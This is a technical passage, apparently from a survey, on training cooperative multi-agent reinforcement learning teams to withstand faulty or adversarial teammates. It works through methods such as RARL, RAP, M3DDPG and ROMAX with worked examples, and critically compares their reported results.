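Random training did not lower the team's win rate in ordinary battles, and it helped against every attack, including the learned ones. It therefore offers some protection against malice, but under the Wolfpack attack the team still lost more than a third of its battles on average. Results varied widely between maps. On 8m, where eight marines fight eight, the randomly trained team won 80.2% of battles under random attack and 40.4% under Wolfpack.

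There is a middle course, in which an algorithm learns when failures should happen. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, add a learned policy called the Switcher to the training loop. At each step it either does nothing or makes one agent fail. The failed agent's actions then come from a random policy or from one trained to do as much damage as possible. The Switcher maximises

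$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{failure at } t]\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward. The cost $c$ means that the Switcher gains from causing a failure only where it expects the failure to cost the team more than $c$. In a traffic task, it concentrated failures at intersections and at the points where vehicles enter or leave. In a particle-world pursuit task, teams trained with the Switcher did much better than teams whose failures came at random times.

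Mguni and colleagues report that this training raised QMIX's final return under failures by 11.1% in the traffic task, 21.4% in the pursuit task and 44.6% in Level-Based Foraging. Each figure comes from the best checkpoints of only three training runs, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. The Switcher also loses some of the simplicity that made random failure attractive, because it adds a second learner to train and another setting, $c$, to tune.

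### When random failure is the right choice

Preparing for malice that never comes is expensive. In the ten-action example, a team that guards against a merely unreliable teammate earns 5 when it could have earned 9.45. If the teammate fails with probability $p$ and a share $q$ of its failures are malicious, not guarding is worth

$$10 - p\,(11 + 99q).$$

At $p = 5\%$, this falls below 5 only when about 90% of failures are malicious. At $p = 10\%$, the threshold is about 39%. A designer who mostly expects flat batteries and broken motors can reasonably train for those and accept a small risk of sabotage.

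This calculation assumes that $p$ and $q$ stay fixed. That is reasonable for broken motors but much less so for attackers, who can strike more often once they discover that the team doesn't guard.

Training against random failures is also adequate when the worst action is not much worse than an average one. If the tenth action earned 0 instead of −100, not guarding would be worth 9.95 with random failures and 9.5 with malicious ones, and the team should not guard in either case.

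Training against learned attackers doesn't reliably protect a team from accidental failures too. In the *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* experiments, a team trained against the Wolfpack attack won 95.9% of its battles under random attack, compared with 89.4% for the team trained on random attacks. But teams trained with three other methods that use learned attackers won only 78.0% to 87.8%. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does report that training against deliberate disruption improved performance when agents were missing.

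Whichever method a designer picks, the simulated failure should resemble the real one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that robustness to one kind of disturbance often fails to carry over to another. For example, a team trained only with teammates that vanish has no experience with one that stays and blocks a doorway.

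## The adversarial training loop, as first built for a single agent

Preparing a team for deliberate attacks, rather than accidental faults, requires training it against an attacker that also learns. Researchers first built this kind of training for single robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies trained in a simulator to keep working on a real robot, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulated ones. They treated the mismatch as an extra force, since unexpected friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. They then trained a second policy to apply the most harmful forces. Most of the team methods in later sections descend from this method, called RARL.

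### The objective and the algorithm

At each step, the agent's policy $\mu$ chooses an action $a^1_t$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses forces $a^2_t$, both from the full state. The agent receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. The objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big].$$

Exact solutions take time exponential in the number of actions, so RARL alternates instead:

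1. Initialise both policies at random.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes with both policies acting, and update the agent for $N_\mu$ rounds.
3. Hold the agent fixed and update the adversary for $N_\nu$ rounds in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then deploy the agent without the adversary.

Any policy-gradient algorithm can do the updates. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, which limits how far one update can move a policy. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) runs the same loop with PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends to multiple agents.

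The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. In simulation, the adversary pushed the foot of the hopper, a one-legged robot, and the torso and both feet of the two-legged half-cheetah. A force limit of zero gives ordinary training, while a very high limit lets the adversary prevent the agent from doing the task at all.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method. These are the returns of the best policy from each set, tested with no disturbance:

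| | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1000 | 5093 | 358 | 3614 | 5418 |
| RARL | 1000 | 5444 | 354 | 3590 | 5854 |

RARL's best policy scored 7% higher than TRPO's best on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, tied on the pendulum, and scored about 1% lower on the other two tasks. Its average over the 50 runs was higher on every task except the pendulum, so much of the benefit in undisturbed conditions seems to come from fewer bad runs. The RARL policies also did better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or friction, and when they trained a new adversary against each frozen policy. But they compared RARL only with ordinary TRPO, so the experiments can't show whether the adversary had to learn or whether random pushes would have worked as well.

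### Why taking turns can go round in circles

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, imagine a robot walking east while an adversary supplies a wind from the north or the south. Reduced to its simplest form, this is a zero-sum game in which the robot earns 1 if it leans into the wind and 0 if it falls over:

| | Wind from north | Wind from south |
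|---|---|---|
| **Lean north** | 1 | 0 |
| **Lean south** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot leans north into a north wind and earns 1. The adversary switches to a south wind, and the payoff drops to 0. The robot then learns to lean south and earns 1 again, the adversary switches back to a north wind, and the robot goes back to leaning north. After four updates, both players are where they started. At the equilibrium, each player picks a direction at random with equal probability, which guarantees the robot an expected payoff of 1/2. Over a full cycle, the players also choose each direction half the time, but training returns only the robot's latest policy, and the adversary can hold that policy to 0 by choosing the opposite wind.

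Smaller steps don't cure this. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot leans north and $q$ the probability of a north wind. The robot's expected payoff is

$$J = \tfrac12 + 2\,(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12).$$

The robot therefore raises $p$ whenever $q > 1/2$, and the adversary lowers $q$ whenever $p > 1/2$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\eta^2}$ with each step, so they spiral outwards. If they take turns making single small steps, they circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. If they take many steps per turn, as in RARL, they return to the full cycle of best responses.

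Deep networks make the problem harder, because the return is a very irregular function of both players' weights. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) attributes the difficulty of finding RARL's equilibrium to this irregularity, and has both players maximise the randomness (entropy) of their policies as well as their rewards. In the wind game, this entropy bonus would pull both players towards the even mixture and damp the circling.

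### Tampering with the agent's actions

RARL needs a simulator that can apply forces to chosen parts of the robot. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019), the adversary instead acts through the agent's own actions, which is closer to a compromised teammate. The paper defines two models, where $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ is the adversary's action and $\alpha$ is the adversary's strength.

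In the probabilistic model (PR-MDP), $\bar a$ replaces $a$ with probability $\alpha$. This is the single-agent original of Liu and colleagues' mixture, and Tessler and colleagues compare it to a sudden shove. In the noisy model (NR-MDP), the executed action is always the blend $(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$, which is more like a steady force, such as unexpected extra weight.

The choice of model affects whether the agent needs to randomise. Suppose that actions range from −1 to 1, $\alpha = 1/2$, and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. In the probabilistic model, the agent can always play 1. This action is executed half the time and earns 1, so the agent averages at least 1/2. In the noisy model, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary can always play −1, which makes the blended action and the reward 0. If the agent instead picks 1 or −1 at random with equal probability,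 it averages 1/2, because the adversary can no longer reliably cancel its action.

In the probabilistic model the two actions never combine, so neither player's best action depends on what the other does at that moment. Tessler and colleagues prove that this model always has a deterministic optimal policy. They also prove that the training loop converges to the equilibrium if each round fully solves the agent's problem and then moves the adversary part of the way towards its best reply. The wind game's endless cycle therefore cannot occur here. The proof assumes exact calculation, and they describe their neural-network version as a heuristic.

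That version extends DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose actor outputs a single deterministic action. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten agent updates for every adversary update, the probabilistic model outperformed ordinary DDPG on most of the simulated robots, even without interference. It failed on InvertedPendulum, possibly because an adversary of that strength stops the agent from learning to balance the pole at all. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent made results worse, although in theory the order should not matter in this model.

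### Overfitting to one adversary

A robot trained against one fixed wind learns to lean into that wind and may fall over when the wind stops. Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this problem by swapping adversaries between training runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against their own but very badly against adversaries from other runs of the same algorithm, a weakness that their high returns at the end of training did not reveal.

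Their remedy, RAP, trains the agent against $n$ adversaries at once:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r\big(s_t,\, a_t + \alpha \bar a^i_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi_i$ are the weights of the agent's and adversary $i$'s networks. Each episode uses one adversary drawn at random, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. Nothing forces the adversaries to differ except their random starting weights and the noise in their updates.

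Adding a third option to the wind game shows why this might help. The robot can now brace itself and earn 0.6 whatever the wind does, which is the most it can guarantee. Alternating best responses never leads to bracing, because leaning the right way earns 1 against any single wind. Against a population with one north wind and one south wind, leaning either way averages 0.5, so bracing is the best response.

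Vinitsky and colleagues tested the finished agents on eight variants of each task with altered friction. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. "Random physics" is a baseline trained with randomly varied mass and friction.

| | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
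| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The population clearly helped on Hopper, helped somewhat on HalfCheetah and made almost no difference on Ant. Agents trained against three adversaries also passed the swap test. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that this could simply mean each adversary was weaker. The Hopper results are evidence against that explanation, but the Ant results do little to rule it out. With total training held constant, returns on Hopper peaked at about three adversaries, perhaps because each adversary in a larger population gets too little training to become a strong opponent.

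### Removing the adversary, or restraining it

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a second learner. They train an extra critic that assumes the worst small change $\delta$ to every future action:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\, \mu(s') + \delta\big).$$

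The algorithm finds $\delta$ by following the critic's gradient for a few steps. It then trains the policy to maximise a weighted sum of the ordinary critic, with weight $\omega$, and the worst-case critic. Nie and colleagues set $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6. When the two critics' gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. Without this step, the undisturbed return on Hopper falls from 3618 to 3073.

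They added the method to TD3, a refinement of DDPG, and compared it with ordinary TD3, TD3 trained with random noise on its actions, and the better of the two models from Tessler and colleagues. Each cell shows the return without interference, then the return under the strongest attack they tried.

| | TD3 | TD3 with noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 5330 / 2130 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
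| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 11167 / 2902 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2887 / 778 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 3830 / 1064 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |

The learned adversary greatly reduced ordinary performance on Ant and HalfCheetah, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Tessler and colleagues reported. The two studies used different code and base algorithms, and adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. The new method's lead is larger and more consistent without interference than under the strongest attack, where its lead on Walker2d is well within the error margins. That attack relies on a learned critic to find harmful actions, so a best-response attacker might do more damage.

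Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, keep the adversary but change what it is paid for. Their method, CoDRA (MMDDPG in an earlier version), has the agent minimise, and the adversary maximise, the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost to the agent and $w_t$ is the disturbing force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it pays the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. The agent's own incentive hardly changes, because for a given adversary policy it still does best by keeping its costs low. Taken literally, the ratio has an odd loophole: if the task costs something even when undisturbed, the adversary can make the ratio as large as it likes by pushing almost imperceptibly. A small constant in the update's denominators should limit this.

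When a cart had to balance a two-link pendulum under a steady push of strength 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA's controllers and in 54% to 100% with those of the main baselines, which included RARL. On the easier single pendulum, RARL beat CoDRA with and without a push. On the two-link task with no push, CoDRA's cost was about a thirtieth of plain DDPG's, so part of its advantage comes from learning the basic task better.

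Lee and Lee also compared RARL with training under random pushes, which the original RARL experiments had not done. On the two-link pendulum, training with random pushes beat RARL when the agents were tested under steady pushes of strength up to 2, so a learned adversary is not always better than noise. CoDRA beat both methods in these tests.

### How the loop fails, and the signs in the learning curves

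The agent's return during training is hard to interpret on its own because, as Vinitsky and colleagues warn, a high return may mean a weak adversary and a low one may mean a weak agent. It helps to plot three curves: the return with no adversary, the return against the current adversary, and the return against saved adversaries from earlier stages and other runs.

| Failure | Signs | Things to try |
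|---|---|---|
| Adversary too strong | All three curves stay low from early on; the adversary uses its full force nearly all the time | A lower limit that rises gradually; more agent updates per adversary update |
| Adversary too weak | The return against the current adversary soon matches the return with none; a freshly trained adversary brings it down sharply | A higher limit; more adversary updates |
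| Overfitting to one adversary | The return against the current adversary is high, but the return against saved ones is low | Several adversaries, or replaying old ones |
| Cycling | The return rises on the agent's turns and falls about as far on the adversary's, and the swings don't shrink | Smaller or fewer updates per turn; an entropy bonus; replaying old adversaries |

The force limit is the hardest setting to get right. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume someone has already tuned the range of disturbances, and that an adversary with too wide a range can choose cases no deployed agent would meet.

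### What changes in a team

In RARL, the adversary applies forces to a robot that still controls all its own motors. When a teammate is compromised, the team also loses that teammate's help. A teammate can ruin a task that needs two agents just by standing still, and training against small changes in other agents' actions, as in M3DDPG, does little to prepare the team for this.

In a team, the source of the disturbance also varies. The half-cheetah's adversary always pushes the same three places, while any member of the team could be a traitor, and usually none is. Defenders trained only under attack would learn to do without teammates that are in fact loyal. Training therefore has to include episodes where every teammate is loyal, without telling the defenders which kind of episode they are in. Some team methods train against a population of attackers, which widens the range of behaviour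 the defenders have to tell apart.

Randomising is also harder for several defenders than for one agent. Suppose two defenders each go left or right, and the team earns 1 only if they go the same way and the attacker goes the other way. If each tosses its own coin, they can guarantee an average of only 1/4, because they split up half the time. With a shared coin, they could guarantee 1/2. Pinto and colleagues could assume that max-min and min-max are equal, but here max-min is 1/4 without a shared coin, while min-max is 1/2, because even an attacker that tosses a coin can't hold the defenders below that. Defenders that act only on their own observations can close the gap only if they share a source of randomness that the attacker can't see, such as a list of random numbers drawn before the episode. A compromised member would also have that list.

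## Perturbing teammates' actions inside the critic

RARL trains a second policy to supply the disturbance. In a team, the centralised critic can supply it with less computation, because it already estimates how the return depends on every agent's action. Its gradient shows which small change in a teammate's action would lower the return most. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) added this idea to MADDPG in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* and called the result M3DDPG.

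### The MADDPG base

In MADDPG, each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$, which turns the agent's observation into one continuous action, such as a force in some direction. It also has a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes all the agents' observations $\mathbf{x}$ and actions as input. Agents can have different rewards $r_i$, so the same algorithm can train opponents. In a purely cooperative task, every $r_i$ is the team's reward.

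The algorithm stores each step of experience in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it. It moves agent $i$'s critic towards the target

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j').$$

Here $\mathbf{x}'$ and $o_j'$ are the next step's observations, while $Q_i'$ and $\mu_j'$ are target networks, copies of the critic and actors that change slowly to keep learning stable. The actor, with weights $\theta_i$, follows the gradient

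$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

The second factor gives the change in agent $i$'s action that would raise the critic's estimate, and the first factor converts it into a change of weights. In both formulas the other agents behave normally. Their actions come from their target actors in the first formula and from the replay buffer in the second.

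### Assuming the worst of everyone else

M3DDPG instead trains agent $i$ as if all the other agents were trying to minimise its value:

$$\max_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}} Q_i\big(\mathbf{x}, \mu_i(o_i), a_{-i}\big)\Big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone's actions except agent $i$'s. The critic's target contains the same minimum at the next state:

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a_{-i}'} Q_i'\big(\mathbf{x}', \mu_i'(o_i'), a_{-i}'\big).$$

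Each target builds on estimates that already contain a minimum, so the critic learns the value of a future in which the others do harm at every step. Small harms add up over a long task. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a disturbance that reduces the reward by 0.01 per step lowers the critic's estimate by about 1.

The critic is a neural network and the actions are continuous, so finding the exact minimum at every update would be far too slow. M3DDPG takes a single gradient step instead:

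$$\hat\varepsilon_j = -\alpha_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad a_j^\star = a_j + \hat\varepsilon_j \quad \text{for every } j \ne i.$$

Li, Wu and colleagues call this multi-agent adversarial learning. They adapted it from adversarial training, in which a classifier practises on inputs altered to mislead it. It needs only one extra gradient computation per update. The full loop runs as follows:

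1. All agents act in the environment, with some exploration noise, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. For each agent $i$, it samples a batch and computes everyone's next actions from the target actors. It shifts the other agents' next actions by $\hat\varepsilon_j$, using the target critic's gradient, and computes $y$ from the shifted actions.
3. It moves the critic towards $y$.
4. It shifts the other agents' stored actions in the same way, using the current critic, and updates the actor to raise $Q_i$ at those shifted actions.
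5. It moves the target networks slightly towards the current ones.

The shifted actions are used only in steps 2 and 4. No agent carries them out, so training episodes never reach the states that sabotage would lead to. The critic's estimates for shifted actions are probably reliable only when the shifts are about as small as the exploration noise, because the replay buffer contains few examples of larger ones.

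### A worked example

Take a one-step task with two agents whose actions should add up to 1:

$$Q = -(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2.$$

Suppose $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0.6$, so that $Q = -0.01$. The gradient with respect to agent 2's action is $-2(a_1 + a_2 - 1) = -0.2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the step is $-0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.02$, which moves $a_2$ to 0.62 and lowers $Q$ to −0.0144.

This step depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten would make it ten times longer. Li, Wu and colleagues found that a fixed $\alpha$ can make learning very unstable as gradients grow and shrink during training. They therefore divide the gradient by its own length:

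$$\hat\varepsilon_j = -\alpha_j \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i.$$

The step now has length $\alpha$ exactly. In the example, it moves $a_2$ to 0.7 and lowers $Q$ to −0.04.

If $a_2 = 0.5$, the actions add up to 1 and the gradient is zero. The raw step is then zero and the normalised step has no direction, so the method finds no attack, even though shifting $a_2$ by 0.1 either way would lower the critic's value by 0.01.

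In this task the missed attack does no damage to the policy. If agent 2 plays 0.6, agent 1 does best with 0.4 whether or not agent 2's action might shift by 0.1, because an overshoot costs as much as a shortfall. The perturbation changes behaviour only where an agent can choose how much to depend on the others. To first order, the normalised step makes agent $i$ maximise

$$Q_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_j \,\big\|\nabla_{a_j} Q_i\big\|,$$

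which is its ordinary value minus a penalty for being sensitive to what others do. For example, suppose agent 1 leaves a share $w$ of a job to agent 2, whose effort is worth 0.6, and does the rest alone at a worth of 0.55. Ordinary training raises $w$ to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, agent 2's effort counts as only 0.5, so agent 1 does nearly everything itself.

The same arithmetic shows that the preparation is mild. If working alone were worth 0.4, agent 1 would still leave the whole job to agent 2, and the team would get 0 if agent 2 were a traitor that did nothing.

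*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar linear approximation to relate ordinary and worst-case values in very large teams, where each agent responds to the average behaviour of the rest. Its method trains the ordinary critic only on cooperative episodes, then keeps it fixed.

### Choosing α

With $\alpha = 0$, M3DDPG is MADDPG. Raising $\alpha$ brings training closer to the worst case it is meant to cover but makes learning harder. If $\alpha$ is too large, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, and the agents may fail to learn a good policy. Li, Wu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for their experiments by searching over 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

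Normalising usually worked, but they still saw unstable training in some hard tasks. They suspect the cause is that the size of the actions can change a lot within an episode, so a fixed shift can be much larger than a small action. Their alternative multiplies the normalised step by $\|a_j\|$, which moves $a_2$ by 0.06, to 0.66, in the quadratic example. However, an agent whose proper action is to stand still has $\|a_j\| = 0$, so training never perturbs it.

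Each agent can have its own $\alpha_j$. Li, Wu and colleagues found that, in tasks with both teammates and opponents, perturbing the opponents' actions and, by a smaller amount, the teammates' actions produced better policies than perturbing the opponents' actions alone. The method's use against disloyal teammates relies on these teammate perturbations, which its designers added because they helped in tasks where no teammate was disloyal.

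### Experiments with declared opponents

The experiments used four particle-world tasks, each with one opponent:

- In covert communication, Alice sends Bob a message, using a key that only they share, while Eve tries to read it.
- In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push the opponent away from it.
- In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target. They have to cover both so that the opponent can't tell.
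- In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey around two obstacles.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested every policy on the same 2,500 starting configurations. They first paired teams and opponents trained by M3DDPG or MADDPG. In all four tasks, the team scored highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG opponent and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG opponent.

They then froze each trained team and trained a new opponent against it from scratch, using the negative of the team's reward as the opponent's reward. The M3DDPG teams kept a higher reward in all four tasks. This second test is more demanding, although how much the new opponent can do depends on the task. Eve can do little without the key, while in physical deception the frozen agents' first moves may reveal the target.

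In both tests the attacker replaced a declared opponent, so the team knew from the start which agent was hostile and never needed its help, neither of which is true with a traitor. The results are therefore good evidence that M3DDPG's policies are harder for an opponent to exploit, but only indirect evidence about Byzantine teammates. Studies with actual traitors do use M3DDPG as a baseline.

### Attacks the gradient misses

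Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single step explores only the worst case near the current actions, and that their agents may behave badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. The step can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose a team earns the total $s = a_1 + a_2$ as long as $s$ stays at or below 1, and loses 9 for every unit above that:

$$Q = s - 10\max(0,\, s - 1).$$

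If agent 2 plays 0.6, ordinary training leads agent 1 to play 0.4, for a payoff of 1. If agent 2 then adds 0.1, the payoff drops to 0.1. Agent 1 could instead play 0.32, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0.82 against any shift of up to 0.1. M3DDPG does not find this policy, even with a perfect critic. Whenever the total is below 1, the payoff's gradient with respect to $a_2$ is positive, so the perturbation reduces $a_2$. Agent 1 learns to contribute more to compensate and ends up at 0.4, where a small increase in $a_2$ sharply lowers the payoff.

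One remedy is to take more gradient steps, as Nie and colleagues do for a single agent, but this adds computation to every update and may not help here, since the nearest downhill direction is still the wrong one. A separate network can also learn the harmful action. *Strategic learning for disturbance rejection in multi-agent systems* (2025) gives each agent adversary networks that approximate the worst inputs its neighbours could choose, and another network for outside disturbances. These networks can change actions more than a single gradient step can, but they reintroduce some of the computation that a learned adversary requires.

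In *ROMAX*, Sun, Kim and How (2021) replace the gradient step with a lower bound on the worst-case value. They point out that the step finds a bad action but perhaps not the worst one, so its value is only an upper bound on the minimum, and raising an upper bound need not raise the minimum. In the example, as agent 1 approaches 0.4, M3DDPG estimates the policy's value under attack at about 0.9, although the true worst case is close to 0.1.

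It starts from the structure of the critic. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. If the teammates' actions can vary within a small ball, $z$ can vary between some limits $l$ and $u$. When $l < 0 < u$, ROMAX allows the output $x$ to be any value that satisfies

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x \ge z, \qquad x \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the true output. Minimising the critic under them is an efficiently solvable linear programme. Its minimum value, $\bar Q_i$, is never higher than the true minimum over the ball. The payoff above is a network with one ReLU unit, and at $a_1 = 0.32$ the relaxation gives exactly 0.82.

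In practice, Sun and colleagues blend two faster bounds. Their settings appear to give at least 90% of the weight to the one that computes each unit's range separately. At $a_1 = 0.32$, this bound would subtract the highest penalty, 0.2, from the lowest total, 0.82, to give 0.62, although no single action of agent 2 produces both. An agent trained on this bound alone would play 0.30 and guarantee 0.80, slightly less than the best possible guarantee.

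ROMAX trains on the mixture $(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i + \kappa_i\,\bar Q_i$ because the bound can be very loose early in training. Each iteration took about 8% longer than a MADDPG iteration.

### What the ROMAX bound certifies

The bound guarantees that, at a given observation, no teammate actions within the ball can push the critic's estimate below $\bar Q_i$, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. For example, if the training data contain no deserting teammates, the critic's estimate for a partial desertion is a guess. The bound also doesn't cover actions outside the ball. The listed maximum radius is 0.1, and a Byzantine teammate can deviate by more than that.

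Sun and colleagues also claim that maximising the lower bound guarantees that the original worst case is maximised. The choice of 0.30 over 0.32 shows that this claim is too strong. Training on the bound raises a lower limit on the worst case, and when $\kappa_i$ is below 1, training only partly aims to raise that limit.

The ROMAX paper presents the method's lack of a step size as an advantage, since M3DDPG is very sensitive to its step size $\alpha$. But ROMAX also requires a radius to be set, and $\alpha$ plays the same role in the normalised version of M3DDPG. The main difference is that ROMAX accounts for the whole ball of perturbations within that radius, while M3DDPG checks only one point on the ball's surface.

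The experiments again used declared opponents. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of each side with each method and played them against one another. The table shows each method's average reward per step, summed over opponents from all three methods. Higher is better in every row.

| Task and role | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, as the prey | −2.36 | −2.05 | −1.17 |
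| Predator-prey, as the three predators | 0.17 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Physical deception, as the two-agent team | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Physical deception, as the lone opponent | −2.30 | −2.40 | −1.70 |

ROMAX has the best result in every row, by a wide margin in predator-prey. For the two-agent team in physical deception, the differences between the three results are well within the error margins, so ROMAX's gain in that task comes almost entirely from playing the opponent's role.

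Sun and colleagues also froze the prey and trained new predators against it, with three random seeds. ROMAX's prey performed best, while M3DDPG's did about as well as MADDPG's. This does not necessarily contradict the 2019 result, because Li, Wu and colleagues had frozen the predators and trained a new prey. Sun and colleagues suggest that a badly tuned step size could explain M3DDPG's weak performance.

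### Everyone hostile at once

Another objection, which a better search does not address, is that M3DDPG prepares each agent for the wrong group of attackers, because it perturbs all the teammates' actions at once. If an agent's value depends equally on each of its nine teammates, the first-order penalty is nine times the loss that one of them could cause with a shift of the same size. Lowering $\alpha$ can keep the agent from becoming too cautious, but it prepares the agent even less for one teammate that deviates completely. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* makes both complaints about M3DDPG and ROMAX.

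M3DDPG is often called too pessimistic, but the evidence for this is limited. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, compared M3DDPG with MADDPG and their own method. M3DDPG scored lowest in cooperative navigation (also called Spread), which is fully cooperative, but did better than MADDPG against their method in the highly competitive predator-prey task. Wang and Wu blame the unrealistic assumption that all other agents are hostile. But they had also changed M3DDPG to prepare for the worst of three wind conditions, so the hostile-teammate assumption may not explain the whole deficit.

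Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, found no such cost in a task where three predators chase one prey. They adapted M3DDPG to a critic that all the agents share, and attacked the finished teams with small changes to both observations and actions. These are the average rewards:

| Agents under attack | MADDPG | M3DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 134.6 | 136.3 |
| One | 131.0 | 131.1 |
| Two | 128.5 | 127.8 |
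| Three | 127.3 | 127.4 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that M3DDPG lost a larger percentage of its reward, and suggest that better training gives an attacker more accurate gradients to exploit. But the rewards under attack are almost identical, so M3DDPG's larger losses mostly reflect its slightly higher reward before the attack. When the attack changed only actions, M3DDPG was about 3 points ahead with one agent under attack, about 4 ahead with two, and level with three. These differences are close to sampling error. The unattacked scores also can't show whether robustness lowers performance when there is no attack, because Guo and colleagues kept only defended models that did about as well as the ordinary ones or better.

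The complaint about insufficient robustness has broader support. Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, including robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. They disturbed either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly, and found that robustness to one kind of disturbance did not reliably predict robustness to the other. They use this to explain why M3DDPG has trouble when a single agent deviates a lot. The explanation is plausible, but the main experiments did not test it directly, because they used policies that ordinary algorithms had trained without disturbances.

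The same study's results are a reason to check simpler measures first. Plain MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better than MAPPO did, which Li, Mao and colleagues attribute to the noise MADDPG adds to actions throughout training. A faster learning rate for the critic than for the actor also tended to help. Better settings improved the robustness of ERNIE, a later defence, by 66% on average. ERNIE penalises a policy whose output changes sharply when its observations change slightly, according to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. M3DDPG doesn't address corrupted observations, as *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) notes.

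Some successors still train for the worst case but define it differently. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains an agent for the worst probability distribution over a fixed collection of possible partners. The agent no longer has to treat everyone as hostile, because the collection can include helpful partners as well as poor ones. The method's guarantee covers only mixtures of partners in the collection.

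*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* drops the adversary altogether. Its method, MIR3, trains in ordinary episodes but changes the reward to

$$r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t),$$

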